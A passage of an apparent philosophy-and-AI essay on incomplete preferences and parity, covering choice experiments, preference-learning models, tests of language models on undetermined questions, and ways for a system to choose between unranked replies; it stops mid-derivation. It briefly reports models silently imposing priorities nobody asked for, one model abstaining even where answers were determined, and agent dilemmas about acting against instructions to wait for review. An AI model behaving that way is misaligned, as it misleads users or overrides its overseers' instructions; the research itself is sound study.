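| Position | B and D | Effect of splitting kindness into three | Two replies that seem on a par in kindness | Explanation of A and B |
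|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto order | unranked | can remove rankings | ranked, if equally honest and their kindness scores differ | nobody has supplied the weights |
| Raz | B is better | none | may be incomparable | no comparison holds |
| Chang | B is better | none | may be on a par | they stand in a positive relation, parity |
| Permissible weightings | B is better, unless weights on honesty above about 0.97 are permissible | none, if the parts share kindness's old weight equally | unranked only if there are several permissible ways to weigh the aspects of kindness | reason permits preferring either |
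| Ignorance | B is better | none | one is kinder or they are equal, but nobody knows which | one is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which |
| Vagueness | B is better | none | "kinder" may be too vague to settle it | "better" is too vague to settle it |

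## Evidence from people and from language models

Someone who won't rank A and B may have incomplete preferences, but they may also be indifferent, unsure of some fact, or inconsistent from one minute to the next. Experimenters have tried to separate these explanations by giving people the option not to choose.

### People who pay to put off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, couldn't decide between two attractive ones and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) opens with this story, which comes from earlier work in psychology. Indifference doesn't explain it well, because an indifferent buyer would have taken either encyclopedia and been better off.

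Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, turned the same idea into an experiment by asking people to choose between lotteries and letting them postpone the decision at a small cost. People did postpone, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Paying to postpone counts against indifference, since an indifferent person gains nothing by waiting. But someone with complete preferences may also pay to keep their options open, for example if they prefer one lottery today but suspect they will feel differently next week. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make this objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, pointing out that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility.

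Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods to test whether people choose more consistently when nobody forces them to choose. Their subjects saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but were hard to compare. One, for example, was wireless but came from a less familiar brand. Some subjects had to take a headset from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now".

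At the end, the experimenters drew one of the menus at random for each subject, who then made a final choice of headset from it. One subject in four won that headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the 2013–14 experiment and 50p in its 2018 successor. Winners who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

A person violates the weak axiom of revealed preference if they take headset X from a menu that includes Y, and take Y from another menu that includes X. According to the *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022), 72% of the 215 subjects who could defer choosing never violated the axiom, compared with 56% of the 130 who couldn't. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.003). Such a difference would be expected if some forced choices were arbitrary picks between headsets the subject couldn't rank.

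Part of the difference may be automatic, because someone who defers makes fewer choices that could contradict one another. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the subjects who could defer were also generally more consistent on several other measures. They found that, for most people who sometimes deferred, a model of incomplete preferences fitted their behaviour better than a model of ordinary rational choice. In the incomplete-preferences model, a person chooses an option if it beats all the others on the menu and defers otherwise.

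Missing information is harder to rule out. In the 2013–14 experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have paid £1 to defer in order to learn more. The 2018 experiment removed that opportunity. The difference was about the same size as in the earlier experiment, 74% against 59%, but with only 122 subjects it could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.121).

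Temperament may matter too. People who deferred scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and indecisive people in the forced group were more likely to contradict themselves. Someone can dislike deciding without having incomplete preferences, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify them. They cite Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and the "assertive" kind, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Only assertive incompleteness would support Raz or Chang.

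### A tie that survives an improvement

Cettolin and Riedl looked for a pattern of choices that no complete ranking would produce. Each subject chose a winning colour, red or black, and then compared two urns of 100 balls. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. Urn B held red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn A's contents were known and varied across a list of 21 rows, from 100 red balls in the first row to 100 black balls in the last, with five more black balls in each row. In every row, the subject could take urn A, take urn B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device selected the urn.

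The list is a small-improvement test with cash prizes. Suppose someone who bets on red thinks urn B gives them a 50% chance of winning. They are indifferent when urn A holds 50 red balls, so they should take urn A in the next row up, where it holds 55, and urn B in the next row down. Anyone with a complete ranking who notices a difference of five balls should therefore tick the middle box at most once. But suppose someone thinks the chance could be anything from 38% to 62%, and prefers an urn only if it is better across that whole range. This person has no preference in the five rows from 40 to 60 red balls.

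About half the subjects ticked the middle box more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl ran the same kind of list with a sure payment in place of urn B, hardly anyone did. If carelessness or an inability to notice small differences explained the result, subjects should have ticked the middle box repeatedly in that list too. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), again reports that about half the subjects fit a model of incomplete preferences. It also rules out a tendency to treat nearby probabilities as the same as an explanation.

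A remaining possibility is that people like choosing at random. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people could set the odds of receiving each of two lotteries, and many chose to randomise over a wide range of prizes. That behaviour also fits a complete ranking in which a mixture of two lotteries can be better than either one, though such a ranking violates the independence axiom. In the urn experiment, randomising almost disappeared when the alternative was a sure payment, so a liking for it would have to depend on the unknown urn.

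For the dispute among philosophers, the more important limit is that the subjects lacked an ordinary fact, the number of red balls in urn B, and didn't have to weigh one value against another. Yet their choices passed the small-improvement test, just as a choice between law and music is supposed to. An epistemicist could welcome this result, because it shows that people who don't know a fact don't always assign it a single probability and rank their options accordingly. A judge who can't rank A or A-plus against B might therefore be ignorant of the correct weight on honesty.

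The label on the middle box also matters. If Cettolin and Riedl are right, many people with incomplete preferences ticked a box labelled "indifferent". An annotator might do the same if no other option fits better.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) report that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision several times, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. These switches don't show which of the three properties failed. Someone may switch because they pick afresh each time between unranked options, because their tastes changed, or because they weren't paying attention.

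What people say while choosing can also reveal indecision. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) reanalyzed 20 interviews in which each person talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, or saying that the choice was difficult. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two of the three decisions. One person compared a patient who had a dependent and 10 more years to live to a patient who had no dependents and 20 more years, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

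That remark doesn't sound like indifference, but it fits all the other accounts, since someone who believes there is a right answer and fears missing it may also sleep badly.

### What a forced label hides and a tie adds

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, states the assumption behind a forced label. If a person's preferences are complete, choosing x when only x and y are available shows that they like x at least as much as y. Without completeness, the choice shows much less. Wang gives three explanations for someone's choice of Lisbon over Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the cities incommensurable and picked one, or found the choice hard at first and then deliberated until they preferred Lisbon. The forced label is the same in all three cases.

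Letting judges declare a tie removes some false victories. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties in the 1960s and 1970s, and Flanigan and Si note that later work on language models found a drawback to ignoring ties. In a simple model of this kind, each reply still has a single score, and a judge declares a tie when two scores are within some margin of each other.

Such a margin can imitate a gap, but only up to a point. Suppose that a judge ties A with B and A-plus with B, but prefers A-plus to A. The model can reproduce this by putting B's score halfway between the other two and setting the margin a little wider than the distance to B. Now improve A-plus by the same amount again, to 8.4 for honesty and 5.2 for kindness, and call the result A-double-plus. If the judge prefers it to A-plus and still ties it with B, the model fails:

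1. A-plus beats A, so their scores differ by more than the margin.
2. A-double-plus beats A-plus, so their scores also differ by more than the margin.
3. A-double-plus is therefore more than two margins above A.
4. B is tied with both, so it is within one margin of each, and they can be at most two margins apart.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Two noticeable improvements in a row can therefore distinguish a gap in a judge's ranking from an inability to notice small differences, which a single improvement can't do. A judge who accepts every weight on honesty between 0.4 and 0.6 should leave B unranked against all three versions of A. A tie option makes the test possible, but someone also has to collect the right comparisons.

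### When priorities conflict within one person

Flanigan and Si model a judge who has several priorities, each of which ranks all the options, and who doesn't always know how to combine them. For any pair of options, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Each priority adds its weight, multiplied by the size of the lead, to the option it ranks higher. Two thresholds then determine the judge's state of mind.

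- If the total evidence on both sides is below the first threshold, the judge is indifferent.
- If there is enough evidence and one side leads by a large enough share of the total, the judge prefers that side.
- If there is enough evidence but the lead is too small a share of it, the judge is in conflict.

In an example of indifference, a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. In an example of conflict, it will hit either the mother of the person judging or 1,000 strangers. A single preference score would be near zero for both pairs.

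The replies about the novel show how the model works, with their scores divided by 10 and honesty and kindness weighted one half each. In this example, the judge needs total evidence of at least 0.01 and a lead of at least 25% of the total. The "comma pair" is the two replies that differ only by a comma.

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Judge's state |
|---|---|---|---|
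| A and B | 0.150 | 0.150 | conflict |
| A-plus and B | 0.160 | 0.145 | conflict |
| A-plus and A | 0.015 | 0 | prefers A-plus |
| A-large and B | 0.225 | 0.100 | prefers A-large |
| B and D | 0.350 | 0.010 | prefers B |
| Comma pair | 0.001 | 0.001 | indifferent |

The model gets all six pairs right, including B and D, which the Pareto order leaves unranked, and the comma pair, which Wang's ensemble would classify as a hard choice. It is also closer to the permissible-weightings view than it looks, because requiring one side to lead by 25% of the total is equivalent to requiring that it stay ahead even if every weight rises or falls by up to a quarter. With two equal priorities, that side must stay ahead at every weight on honesty from 0.375 to 0.625. So "conflict" in this model could still reflect permissible weightings, vagueness or ignorance.

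The paper's first theorem shows that Bradley-Terry and similar models are exactly the special case in which both thresholds are zero and each priority can be applied to one decision without knowing how the system handles the others. With thresholds of zero, a judge can't be conflicted or indifferent between A and B, so the models treat the judge's answer as noise around a score difference of zero.

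A second theorem drops the requirement that each priority can be applied to each decision separately. Suppose a system will give away two identical goods, one at a time, to Ann or Bob. A judge cares mostly about fairness and a little about Ann, who is family. The interviewer asks her who should get the first good. If the second will go to Bob, giving the first to Ann is fairer. If the second will go to Ann, giving the first to Bob is fairer by just as much. The judge doesn't know which will happen and gives both possibilities equal weight, so the fairness considerations cancel out and she answers "Ann" because Ann is family. She gives the same answer about the second good.

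A learner who sees only these answers will conclude that the judge cares only about family, so it will give Ann everything. If the judge gives fairness 90% of the weight and family 10%, this policy loses 0.85 on the paper's measure of value, while the worst possible policy loses 0.9. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of such data would help, because the answers are the same however much weight fairness has, as long as another priority has some weight.

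The proof depends on the judge treating all the possibilities for the other decisions alike. In practice, a judge who is told that the second good will go to Ann can take that into account. The theorem is still a serious warning about comparing single replies, since a person may want a model to be even-handed across thousands of conversations and be unable to express this when comparing two answers to one prompt.

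Neither theorem shows that an observer can tell conflict from indifference. Flanigan and Si studied that distinction by simulating a judge with known weights that compared pairs of candidates described by five features. When the judge was in conflict or indifferent but had to answer, it chose at random, followed its most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like itself. When a learner treated these answers as real preferences, its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case.

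The simulated learner did far better when the judge could report indecision. In one setting, its total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when the judge was forced to choose, even though the forced answers followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The error was 0.34 when the learner discarded every question on which the judge was undecided, which Drago and colleagues describe as current practice. An answer of "I can't decide" is informative because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is either nearly balanced or very weak.

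Separate buttons for conflict and indifference barely improved on a single button for both, so engineers may not need the distinction to learn the weights. They may still need it to decide what the system should do, because either choice is acceptable when people are indifferent, as they are to whether the trolley hits the bag or the sandwich. The simulated judge's reports of conflict and indifference were accurate apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the button to avoid thinking.

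### Is behaviour enough?

Wang claims that nobody can clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty from choices alone, because incommensurability is defined through conceptual and normative reflection. The Lisbon example shows that this is right for a single choice.

The claim seems too strong as applied to equality when we have a whole pattern of choices. Wang himself uses the small-improvement test to separate incommensurable options from equal ones, and Cettolin and Riedl ran a version of it using only people's choices. Their result also assumes that people who can't rank the urns will often let a random device decide. Without some such assumption, any set of choices fits several theories. But inferring an ordinary preference from a choice requires an assumption too, and few people conclude that behaviour can't reveal ordinary preferences.

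Wang's claim holds up much better for uncertainty. In the urn experiment, missing information produced the pattern of a gap, so the pattern can't rule out missing information as the cause. An experimenter can open the urn, count the balls and see whether the subject now has a preference. There is no similar way to reveal the correct weight on honesty, if one exists. The best available substitute is to give judges more time and more facts and see whether the gap closes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that subjects in the forced group became more consistent during the experiment just by thinking, without new outside information. An epistemicist would say that those subjects discovered which headset they liked better, while someone closer to Wang's third explanation would say that they formed a new preference.

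### Language models that fill in the missing ranking

A language model can describe a choice as hard and still fail to detect, when it has to answer, that the information it has doesn't support an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* by giving models a description of a person's preferences and asking questions about it. The description determined the answers to some questions but not to others matched with them. An answer to an undetermined question counted as correct only if the model indicated that nobody could tell.

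Some questions asked for an item's place in a person's ranking, and these have no answer if the item isn't on the list. Others asked whether a person prefers one item or bundle to another, or how many people do. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-source OSS-120B, and each received every type of question 30 times. In the main comparison, the lists had 50 items or at least 100. All four models were much less accurate on undetermined questions, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero. Among these questions, they did best when an item was visibly missing from a list and worst on comparisons, where they had to work out that the information given didn't determine an answer.

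The bundle questions are the closest to the case of A and B. Suppose Ann ranks four books from first to fourth.

- One bundle holds her first and third choices, and another holds her second and fourth. She likes the first better than the second and the third better than the fourth, so the bundle with her first choice wins item by item.
- One bundle holds her first and fourth choices, and another holds her second and third. Each bundle now wins on one book, and her ranking of single books doesn't settle which bundle she would rather have.

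On pairs of the second type, the correct answer is that the ranking doesn't settle which bundle is better, but all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item. They did this even when that bundle held only one item and the other held 20. A few responses included a statement that the model was making an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues rescored those responses as correct, the difference in accuracy between determined and undetermined questions hardly changed.

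The models followed a lexical priority that nobody had asked them to use. If a model handles reward scores the way it handles bundles, it might settle a trade-off that an engineer had left open, without flagging that it had done so. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test this, and their result may not carry over, because a ranking of items differs from a list of scores.

The experiment also doesn't test whether models recognise parity or incomparability. Ann may firmly prefer one of the two bundles even though the list of single books doesn't show it. The right answer, "I can't tell from this list", expresses ignorance of her preference. A model could learn to give that answer every time and still assume that one option is better in every fully described choice.

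Another set of questions described a person's preferences as a partial order, stating only some of the comparisons. To decide whether the person prefers x to y, a model has to look for a chain of stated comparisons linking the two. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when no chain existed, for example by counting how many other items each one beat, or else rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called items incomparable when a chain did connect them, so they scored well on the undetermined questions and badly on the determined ones. A high rate of "incomparable" answers is therefore evidence that a model can recognise incomparable pairs only if it also ranks the pairs that have a ranking.

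Letting the models abstain had mixed effects. Hosseini and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice and added the option "there is not enough information to decide". Correct abstentions rose by an amount that varied by task. On the partial orders, the option helped Gemini identify undetermined pairs, but Claude chose it even when the answer was determined. Claude's overuse of the option resembles Flanigan and Si's worry that people will press the button to avoid thinking.

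### Coherence tests that leave no room for a gap

Researchers have also studied whether language models have coherent preferences of their own. Most of this work can't detect gaps in those preferences because its methods assume there are none. Wang looked at studies that compare models with expected utility theory and other economic benchmarks. He found that they all assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and that its choices reveal which.

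In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models as agents in three dilemmas, each designed to have two defensible answers. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The agent can either act or leave the matter to people. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and five levels of severity. They ran each ambiguous combination 100 times and scored four properties.

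- Stability means that rewording the dilemma doesn't change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, the model may change its verdict at some point but doesn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness means that the model doesn't act in about half the runs and hold back in the rest.
- Pareto viability means that the model doesn't choose an option that everyone affected considers worse, when it has permission to choose the better one.

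No model did well across all three dilemmas. Rewording alone changed a model's rate of action by as much as 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models aren't yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to.

The result is worrying for anyone who deploys such an agent, but it is little evidence of whether the model has a gap. If acting and waiting are on a par, then on Chang's view neither choice is a mistake. Yet a model that picks at random will act about half the time and fail the test of decisiveness. If it picks by some irrelevant cue, such as the wording, it will fail the test of stability too. Only failing the test of Pareto viability is a fault according to every position in the dispute. The agent could wait for a person, and consistent waiting counts as decisive. But waiting was one of the two options in each dilemma, so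 the researchers couldn't infer from it that the agent found the options unranked.

Cycles raise the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and Libert and colleagues, citing that work, say that such cycles "unambiguously indicate an incoherent policy". Consider a judge who always prefers A-plus to A but finds B unranked against both, and who tosses a coin when forced to choose. A quarter of the time, this judge will complete a cycle by choosing A over B and B over A-plus. Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives", and the headset experiments suggest that they were right about people.

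Researchers could run the headset experiment on a language model. They would force a choice in half the trials and let the model defer at a cost in the others, then check whether its choices were more consistent when it could defer. They would also need to include pairs with an obvious winner, such as B and D, because a model that defers on those too is just avoiding choices in general.

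## One forced choice: pick, draw lots, ask or commit

If the model defers, the person who asked about their father's novel gets no opinion or has to answer a question first, and either result may be better or worse for them than reply A or reply B. A system that can't rank A and B therefore needs a rule for what to send, and that rule must also cover sending nothing.

### A gap always leaves something to choose

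The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. In a complete order these are the same options, but when some options can't be compared, an option can be maximal without being optimal. If every weight on honesty from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible and A-plus and B are the only options, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

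If "better" is transitive, any finite set of options contains a maximal one, meaning one that no other option beats. You can find it by starting with any option and moving to a better one whenever there is one. Transitivity ensures that you never return to an earlier option, so you must eventually reach one that nothing beats. A gap in the ranking therefore never justifies failing to choose. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which to eat. Even if neither haystack was ranked against the other, eating either was better than starving.

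Refusing and delaying are also options and should be scored. Suppose that "I'd rather not judge it" scores 5 for honesty and 3 for kindness. A and B both dominate it, so being unable to rank A against B is no reason to refuse. Asking whether the person wants a frank assessment might do better, say 7 on both values. The question then beats both replies, because its total is 7 at every weight, while A and B never exceed 6.8 within the permissible range. But asking also delays the reply. If the delay takes more than 0.2 points off the question's total, the question becomes unranked against both replies, and if it takes off more than 0.8, both replies are better.

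Being maximal is a fairly weak requirement. A plain reply that scores 6.4 on both heads would be maximal, because A and B each beat it at some permissible weights and lose to it at others. Yet at every weight, either A or B scores at least 6.5, so the plain reply is never the best of the three at any permissible weighting. Isaac Levi's theory of choice under conflicting values would exclude it, because he admits only options that are best on some weighting.

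### Picking

If several options remain, a system could just take one, which Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called picking in 1977. On their view, as Chang (2017) summarises it, a rational person picks between equally good options because reasons don't determine which one to take. Raz can extend the idea to incomparable options, since he counts both as eligible. Once comparing the options can't narrow them further, continuing to compare them wastes time. Laitinen and Sahlgren consider a similar rule for robots, which would treat the options in a hard choice as good enough, flip a coin and move on. They call it "worth a closer look", but warn that a robot would first have to recognise such cases.

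Chang resists the extension because she thinks each relation between options calls for its own response. On her view, people should choose the better option and pick between equals, but between incomparable options they can only "plump", which means selecting one without exercising their reason. Parity calls for a fourth response, and she thinks settling it by a coin flip would be irrational. The tidiness of this scheme is weak evidence for it. Someone can think that equality, incomparability and parity all permit picking without contradicting anything we know about the three relations.

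A more persuasive objection comes from Tenenbaum's (2024) story, in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, about a professor called Mary. Her colleagues often ask her whether to retire early. She works through each person's finances and plans, and always concludes that retiring and staying on are on a par. When she faces the same choice, she has no reason to think she is different, so she is practically certain that her options are on a par too. It would still be bizarre for her to pick one without thinking about it.

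Tenenbaum objects to the explanation that Mary might be wrong and should check, because checking has a different focus. An investor who is fairly sure that bonds are better than bitcoin but keeps deliberating will tend to look for mistakes in the calculations, whereas Mary would think about her grandchild and her students, just as she would if the question were open. Tenenbaum's own explanation draws on Kant's contrast between an action that merely conforms to duty and one done from duty. This suggests that a coin toss could give Mary a permitted option without being a proper exercise of her judgment.

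None of this applies to a choice between a lemon tart and an éclair, which Tenenbaum thinks only an anxious gourmet would find hard. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but not between the two options facing Sartre's student. Tenenbaum adds that if Mary told a colleague, Larry, that his options were bound to be on a par, he shouldn't decide on that basis alone. If a language model correctly reported that a user's career options were on a par, the user would still have to deliberate, as Larry would.

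### Lotteries and second criteria

A pick can follow any whim or habit, whereas a lottery fixes the chances in advance, which matters when people have competing claims. Suppose two patients need the same liver and their claims are on a par. A doctor who picks might favour the more talkative patient every time without noticing, but a lottery gives each an equal chance. John Broome has argued elsewhere that an equal chance partly satisfies the claim of the person who loses. Wang says that randomising is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fair, citing Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2021). Icard also argues that randomising can help an agent with limited memory, but that benefit is unrelated to whether values are hard to compare.

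Fairness gives much less support to a lottery between A and B than to one for a single liver, because the model can give two people the same reply. Suppose a brother and sister separately ask the same model about the novel, and chance gives him the frank reply and her the gentle one. When they compare replies, she may reasonably ask why the model treated them differently.

A system can also apply a second criterion when the main ones leave several options, for example by sending the shortest of the remaining replies. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, report that Levi recommends this, applying further values in turn while several options remain. Anders Herlitz has shown that such two-step rules can violate a basic condition of consistent choice, that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice.

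1. Suppose that A is the shortest reply, B is longer, and A-plus is longer still because its improvements take up space.
2. With all three available, A-plus beats A, so A drops out. B is shorter than A-plus, so the system sends B.
3. Now remove A-plus. Nothing beats A any more, and A is shorter than B, so the system sends A.

A defender could accept the reversal, since A-plus did rule out A. But the system would then send different replies depending on whether it had happened to draft A-plus, even though it never sends A-plus. It is also unclear why brevity should count only after the first comparison. If brevity affects how good a reply is, the comparison should have included it from the start. Chang makes the same objection to Raz's use of wanting a pear.

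### Asking a person

Chang wants a machine to wait for a person when options are on a par, because she thinks a coin flip between them is never "intrinsically permissible". In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that a coin flip is always allowed in three other situations, and she gives a separate reason for each.

- Someone who is uncertain is in effect choosing between two black boxes.
- Incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice.
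- When a concept is vague, people may tighten it arbitrarily in one direction or another.

Her claim about uncertainty seems too strong. The black boxes are a good comparison only if the evidence favours neither option. The designer who is unsure of the correct weight on honesty doesn't know whether A-plus is better than B, but A-plus has the higher expected total, so she has no reason to toss a coin.

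The claim about parity is weaker than it looks, because "intrinsically" refers only to how the options themselves compare. Chang treats saving time as an extrinsic ground, so she could let a busy traveller flip a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang thinks the traveller needs no such reason, and says Chang would still find something wrong with the coin flip. This difference hardly matters to a designer, since most small choices aren't worth interrupting someone over.

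Fast choices are a bigger problem for the proposal. A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs in a single journey, and Wang argues that handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. He expects the same difficulty in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user, which works but makes the robot less autonomous. They also suggest that other people affected by a machine should perhaps have a say too. For example, a car's owner may not be the right person to decide how much risk it should impose on cyclists.

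Even when there is time, it isn't obvious which choices people should keep. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that high stakes don't settle this, since we already let software trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. He thinks it depends on the structure of the choice. When there is a correct answer, people act like detectives, and a machine may be better at finding it. In a hard choice, people act like authors who decide who they are, and they give up that power if they delegate the choice. This explains well why people shouldn't let an app choose between music and accountancy for them, but it is less convincing for the many hard choices that don't define anyone, such as how to lay out a delivery route.

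People may also be better off not making some hard choices. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome it when nobody is responsible for what an autonomous machine does. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the liver may be troubled by that choice for years, and letting a machine draw lots could spare her that. A random pick cuts the link between a system's internal states and its choice. Wang, by contrast, sees this as a reason for anyone who hopes to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices to want something other than a lottery.

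### Committing

Chang thinks people can do more than pick when options are on a par. Most reasons are "given", meaning their source lies outside the person's will. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so create a "will-based reason" to take it. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher, although she didn't before. Given reasons still limit this power, so an act of will can't create a sufficient reason to murder someone.

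Chang's argument for will-based reasons has three steps.

1. Committing isn't a kind of belief, desire, intention or plan. It is willing something to be a reason.
2. Someone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that they can succeed, much as someone who stipulates the meaning of a word presupposes that they can give it that meaning.
3. It is implausible that an independent principle hands out reasons to people on condition that they try to create them.

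So if commitments change people's reasons, the will is the source of the change. But presupposing that a commitment succeeds doesn't guarantee that it does, just as presupposing that a spell works doesn't make it work. Chang also appeals to freedom, arguing that people who could only discover reasons and obey them would be slaves to those reasons. But Raz's view already gives people some freedom, since they can choose among eligible options without creating new reasons.

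Tenenbaum asks how anyone could deliberate about which commitment to make. If given reasons favoured committing to tax accounting over landscaping, accounting would be the better career, and the two would not have been on a par. If created reasons favoured it, we would have to ask what led the person to create them. Chang could reply that a commitment needn't result from further deliberation, but then commitment doesn't explain why Mary goes back over the ordinary reasons for and against retiring.

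Chang allows people to "drift" instead of committing, for instance by going into law because it is safe or will please their parents. She counts drifting as rational because it doesn't go against their given reasons. It is hard to see why drifting is acceptable if a coin flip isn't, since neither goes against the given reasons or involves commitment.

Chang told Cherwell that even sophisticated machines can't exercise the power to commit on our behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots lack this power, and they doubt that designers can supply it in advance. A robot programmed to prefer one option no longer recognises the choice as hard, and the programmed preference creates new hard choices elsewhere. If a designer favours kindness by narrowing the permissible weights on honesty from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.49, B becomes better than A but is still unranked against A-plus. Laitinen and Sahlgren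 also doubt that designers have the authority to settle users' choices beforehand. They compare doing so to rigging a voting machine, which is an exercise of power but not of a voter's power.

This affects Chang's own project. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, a hiring committee that resolves a flagged case would also help shape how the algorithm works afterwards, and an experimental app would invite individuals to make commitments about their own hard choices. For Chang, a commitment lasts only as long as the person stands behind it, and they can withdraw it a moment later. An algorithm that applies the committee's decision to later cases turns it into a policy. That may be useful, but the committee members won't make a new commitment about the next pair of candidates unless the system refers that case to them too.

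Wang calls the gap between people's and machines' ability to resolve hard choices the Resolution Problem. He doesn't rely on will-based reasons. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from having no preference to having one through deliberation that changes one's priorities. A coin flip or a fixed set of weights selects an option without resolving the choice. Some systems can already modify their own reward models, but Wang says they do so within frameworks that people design for human purposes. He admits that he relies on expert opinion for the claim that no known system can resolve hard choices as people do, because it is hard to prove that no such system exists.

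Wang is also unsure that anyone should build such a system. It could revise its objectives in ways that conflict with ours, and the line between adjusting priorities within limits and rewriting them freely may be hard to draw. Objectives that change would also be harder to track and explain. People may want to make some trade-offs themselves, however capable the machine is. He concludes that if neither asking a person nor picking is suitable, we have some reason to consider letting the system resolve the choice, but he leaves open whether that reason is strong enough.

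In the example of the novel, the case for commitment looks weak. Even if a model could commit itself to kindness and so gain a reason to be gentle, that wouldn't give the grieving person a reason to want the gentler reply.

### Looking for a better option

Sometimes the best response to two unranked options is to find a third. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Their interests seem purely opposed until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. They can then distinguish several ways of dividing the orange, including one that is better for both.

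A and B are finished texts, so we can apply this idea only by treating each as one way of carrying out a plan. Suppose the system has considered a "frank verdict" only in outline and expects it to score 8 for honesty and 5 for kindness. It then identifies two equally likely ways to write it. A blunt list of faults would score 7.5 for honesty and 1.5 for kindness. A version that explains each fault through what the father was trying to do would score 8.5 on both. The averages are still 8 and 5, but the second version dominates both the blunt one and the gentle reply B, so the system can send it without deciding how much honesty is worth.

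London and Mohseni prove, under three main conditions, that refining an option this way has a positive probability of resolving a conflict between two values.

- One value favours one option, and the other value favours the other.
- On each value, the current score of the option equals the score that the agent expects it to have after refinement. The agent can't already expect the option to turn out better than it looks.
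- The agent's expectations leave room for success. Technically, the support of the probability distribution over results contains an open region in which a refined option is at least as good as all the others on both values and better on one.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third condition, because any open region inside the support has positive probability by definition. The theorem doesn't specify how large that probability is, and the probability describes the agent's expectations, which may be wrong. Still, it is a useful reminder that a conflict between two drafts may be due to the drafts themselves. A range of permissible weights also makes it easier for a refined reply to beat B, since it can then do so without dominating B.

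Refinement takes time, so London and Mohseni also give a stopping rule for cases in which each refinement carries the same time penalty and the expected gains shrink towards zero. An agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. With expected gains of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 points and a penalty of 0.08, it should refine three times, for an expected net gain of 0.46. But this rule assumes a single scale of value. If there is no agreed way to weigh honesty against kindness, the system may be unable to determine whether making a reply more honest justifies the delay. It could stop once the next expected gain is smaller than the penalty under every permissible weighting, but if only some weightings favour stopping, it still has no settled way to choose between stopping and continuing.

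### What training chooses by default

Even if engineers add no rule for choosing between unranked options, training gives the model one. When engineers train a language model on a reward, they commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. We can work out the best policy for a single prompt by moving a tiny amount of probability from B to A.

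1. The expected reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B).
2. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and log(π(B)/π_ref(B)), where π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference.
3. At the best policy the two changes are equal, since otherwise moving more probability one way or the other would help.

Rearranging gives the odds of A against B:

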